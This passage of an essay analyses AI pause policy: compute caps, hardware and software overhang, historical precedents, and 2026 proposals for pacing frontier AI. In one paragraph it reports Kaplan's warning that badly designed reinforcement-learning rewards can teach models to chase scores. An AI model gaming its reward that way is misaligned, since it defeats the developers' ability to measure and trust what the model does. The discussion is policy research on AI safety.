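The fixed cap leaves developers with ten times as much headroom when AGI arrives, but the efficiency gap is less than a third as large because researchers keep improving their methods. Whether this is better or worse depends on which overhang does more to speed up takeoff. A full halt, like the earlier example of waiting, increases headroom but not the efficiency gap. The limit on chips is the only policy here that reduces any overhang without increasing another. It doesn't delay AGI in the model, because there is enough headroom for training runs to keep growing, but it probably would in practice, since developers also need chips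 for experiments and customers.

The insight overhang isn't in the table because it depends on discoveries nobody has made. A full halt should increase it, since hardware accumulates while nobody looks for the insight. A limit on chips should reduce it by making the largest attainable run smaller. A cap on training runs could increase or reduce it, because researchers keep searching. They might search harder because they can't scale up, though Stein-Perlman doubts that much effort would move from scaling to algorithms. Or they might miss an invention whose value, like the transformer's, is only clear at larger scale.

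If developers catch up fully when a two-year cap ends, AGI in the hard world arrives after 5.6 years with the same overhangs as without a cap. The sudden jump is disruptive, but it happens more than three years before AGI, so people have as much time with systems close to AGI as they would have had without the cap. A cap is more dangerous if it is in force when AGI would otherwise have arrived, because catching up then takes developers straight past the systems safety researchers most want to study.

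A fixed cap also loses its effect as methods improve. In the easy world, where AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, threefold yearly software progress brings the requirement down to the cap of 10^26 FLOP after 4.2 years. Someone can then legally build AGI while the largest attainable run is about 4,700 times bigger than the one they used. With tenfold yearly progress, the requirement reaches the cap in two years. If the cap still holds, nobody can legally use the extra compute to train a larger successor. But a cap on training doesn't stop anyone from running millions of copies of the AGI, and those copies could look for better methods that fit under the cap.

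### When slowing research backfires

The halt to research on methods makes takeoff more dangerous by two measures, because there are more copies of the first AGI and it has more software improvements left to find. The model of backfire risks discussed earlier predicts the same, and its author meant it to contribute to the debate about pausing AI.

In that model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each of which can improve only by a fixed amount. Before takeoff, developers use up about 3.7% of the remaining improvement each year. Takeoff begins when total capability reaches the equivalent of 10^36 FLOP. Improvement then becomes about a hundred times faster, adjusted for delays such as the time it takes to build hardware. Software has the shortest delays, which is partly why takeoff uses up the software overhang fastest.

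The number of copies that developers can run also affects the speed. But the author assumes that identical copies partly duplicate each other's work, so ten times as many copies do only about three times as much research.

If people pause software research while investment continues, developers reach the takeoff threshold with more hardware and worse methods. In the model, such a pause therefore has much the same effect as an increase in investment. The model also implies that open-source developers might make takeoff safer, because they can't afford huge training runs and have to improve efficiency instead.

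The result assumes that the pause mainly slows software, and the model ignores the extra time people would have for safety research. A commenter objected that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. Countries that had learned to enforce a pause might also be able to make developers go much more slowly than the technology allows. This objection seems fair, and the model can't represent it.

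Still, one current proposal comes close to the model's bad case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* includes limits on using AI to automate AI research in its list of the main ways to slow down. If developers accepted such limits but kept enlarging their training runs, they would leave software improvements for the first AGI to find.

### Overhang in other technologies

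Whether developers catch up after a pause is partly a historical question. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and summarised his answer to the title question as "No."

Heninger looked for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while an important input to it kept improving. If overhang is common, progress after such a pause should be unusually fast until the technology returns to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

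The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, though the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Heninger notes that few people spent much money on record-breaking cars. If the record had been more important, somebody might have used a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

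The graph for optical cables looks even more like overhang, with a pause followed by a rapid return to the trend. The pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Since that cause was technical, Heninger doesn't count the pause as a precedent for a legal one, although it does resemble the case where AGI needs a missing insight.

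The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger found no comparable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs. Nuclear power became much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Its supporters think looser rules could reduce building costs tenfold, to their 1960s level. If progress had been accumulating throughout, simply extending the 1960s trend would predict a millionfold reduction.

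Heninger gives three possible reasons why overhang is rare. First, governments seldom repeal a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), then replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Second, bans end the excitement that brings money and talented people into a new field, and the people are especially slow to return. Third, a ban can slow progress in the input itself. Makers of jet engines didn't depend on customers who wanted to break speed records, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, so a ban on AI could slow improvements in the chips.

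In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same examples. One argued that nuclear power has a "design overhang", because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that companies mostly haven't built. This reader predicted that if the rules changed, growth would be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and then faster. Heninger replied that his examples look only somewhat like overhang, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like it.

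Those hundreds of graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the technologies never had an external pause while an important input kept improving. The land speed record, one of the few relevant cases, did show some catch-up. The search gives good reason to doubt that catch-up is automatic, but we can't use it to estimate how likely catch-up is for AI, where a developer with spare chips can use them as soon as the law allows. Heninger's point that governments rarely repeal bans completely is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how similar AI is to cars or reactors.

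### Time now and time later

Even if developers partly catch up, a pause can still be worthwhile. Suppose they later recover a share r of the time lost to it. A one-year pause then gains a year now and loses r years later, so it is worth it if:

value of a year now > r × value of a year later

The share of lost time that developers recover after a pause, r, is 1 if they catch up fully and 0 if progress resumes at the old rate. In Christiano's break-even example, r is 0.5 and later time is twice as valuable as earlier time. If later time is ten times as valuable, a pause is worth it only if developers recover less than a tenth of the lost time.

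Christiano made the argument in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), in which the AI safety company Conjecture argued that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad except in extreme circumstances. He thought that making AI look a year more advanced might bring AGI only half a year closer, because training new researchers, building products and raising investment would still take time. So he thought acceleration did less harm than it seemed. He added that the effect differs between kinds of research. Avoiding an obvious idea, such as having models write out their reasoning, gains little time because somebody will add it quickly later.

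A researcher at AI Impacts thought Christiano was probably right that faster progress now means slower progress later, but reported preliminary evidence against it. If technologies follow an underlying trend, progress should slow after a large advance until the trend catches up. If advances just add up, the later rate shouldn't change. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate. This favours the resume model, because if advances add up, progress lost in a pause would stay lost. But the dataset was small and the researcher hadn't done rigorous statistics.

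In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman agrees that time near the end is more valuable but says that buying time now mostly doesn't use up time later. If a government adopts a policy that slows dangerous AI now, similar policies probably become more likely in future. His main exception is a leading company that slows down alone, since it can use up its lead only once.

The extra value of later time depends on how close AGI already is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to solve. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, a year now and a year just before AGI have become closer in value. If a later year is worth only 1.5 times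 as much, a pause is worth it even if developers recover 60% of the lost time.

### The 2026 proposals

Altman publicly backed Amodei's call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Three and a half years earlier, he had given less overhang as a reason to prefer short timelines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn reports that the strongest argument Pachocki saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. This argument differs from Altman's and could be right even if a pause stored up no progress.

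In a second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. None of them is about overhang. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei still hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country.

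Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the idea, developers would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Stein-Perlman suggested a similar rising cap in 2023, but on compute rather than results. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered loss a much better measure than compute alone, because better methods account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

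Under a compute cap, methods can improve until developers can train AGI without exceeding the cap. A limit on loss avoids this problem, at least for the first stage of training. But while developers wait for the limit to change, they can store up chips and better methods, then reach the next limit almost as soon as they are allowed to. The size of the steps between limits therefore matters a great deal.

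Progress can also continue in the later stages of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including a delay before companies use a new model to develop its successor.

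Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving chips from research that makes AI more capable to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They estimate that limiting that share to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company would keep its chips running, so if the limit ended suddenly, the company could increase its research compute about 4.3-fold within weeks. That is about a year's growth in the arrival model, where compute grows fourfold a year. The company would still lack the results of the experiments it hadn't done, so it probably wouldn't recover the whole year. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

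Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops leading models, expected research to continue but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Stein-Perlman had already pointed out in 2023 that developers who stop only deployment can keep learning how to build stronger models. Safety researchers could still study the models if companies shared them, but everyone else would have less chance to adapt. When companies finally released the models, the public would experience a jump in capabilities even though development had never paused.

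Competition with China affects whether an American limit would end suddenly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. Each further step in capability also takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead, which would make a panicked repeal less likely. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have developers resume as slowly as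 they could without losing to China, so even a failed pause wouldn't have to end with a rush to catch up.

The proposal that deals most directly with spare hardware came from more than two dozen researchers in October 2026. They would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models and replace those chips with "inference-only" ones that can run existing models. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could make them run only approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group add that governments would phase out the old chips so nobody could use them in a renewed race. The proposal would reduce scale-up headroom, and also the copies overhang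 if the new chips couldn't run an unapproved AGI.

The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency still tripled every year, the easy world's AGI would need only 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after ten years, which 65 H100s could perform in 100 days. Without large experiments, efficiency would probably improve much more slowly. But even at half the original rate, measured in orders of magnitude, about 16,000 H100s would be enough, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands the group expects an evader would need to train a model well beyond today's.
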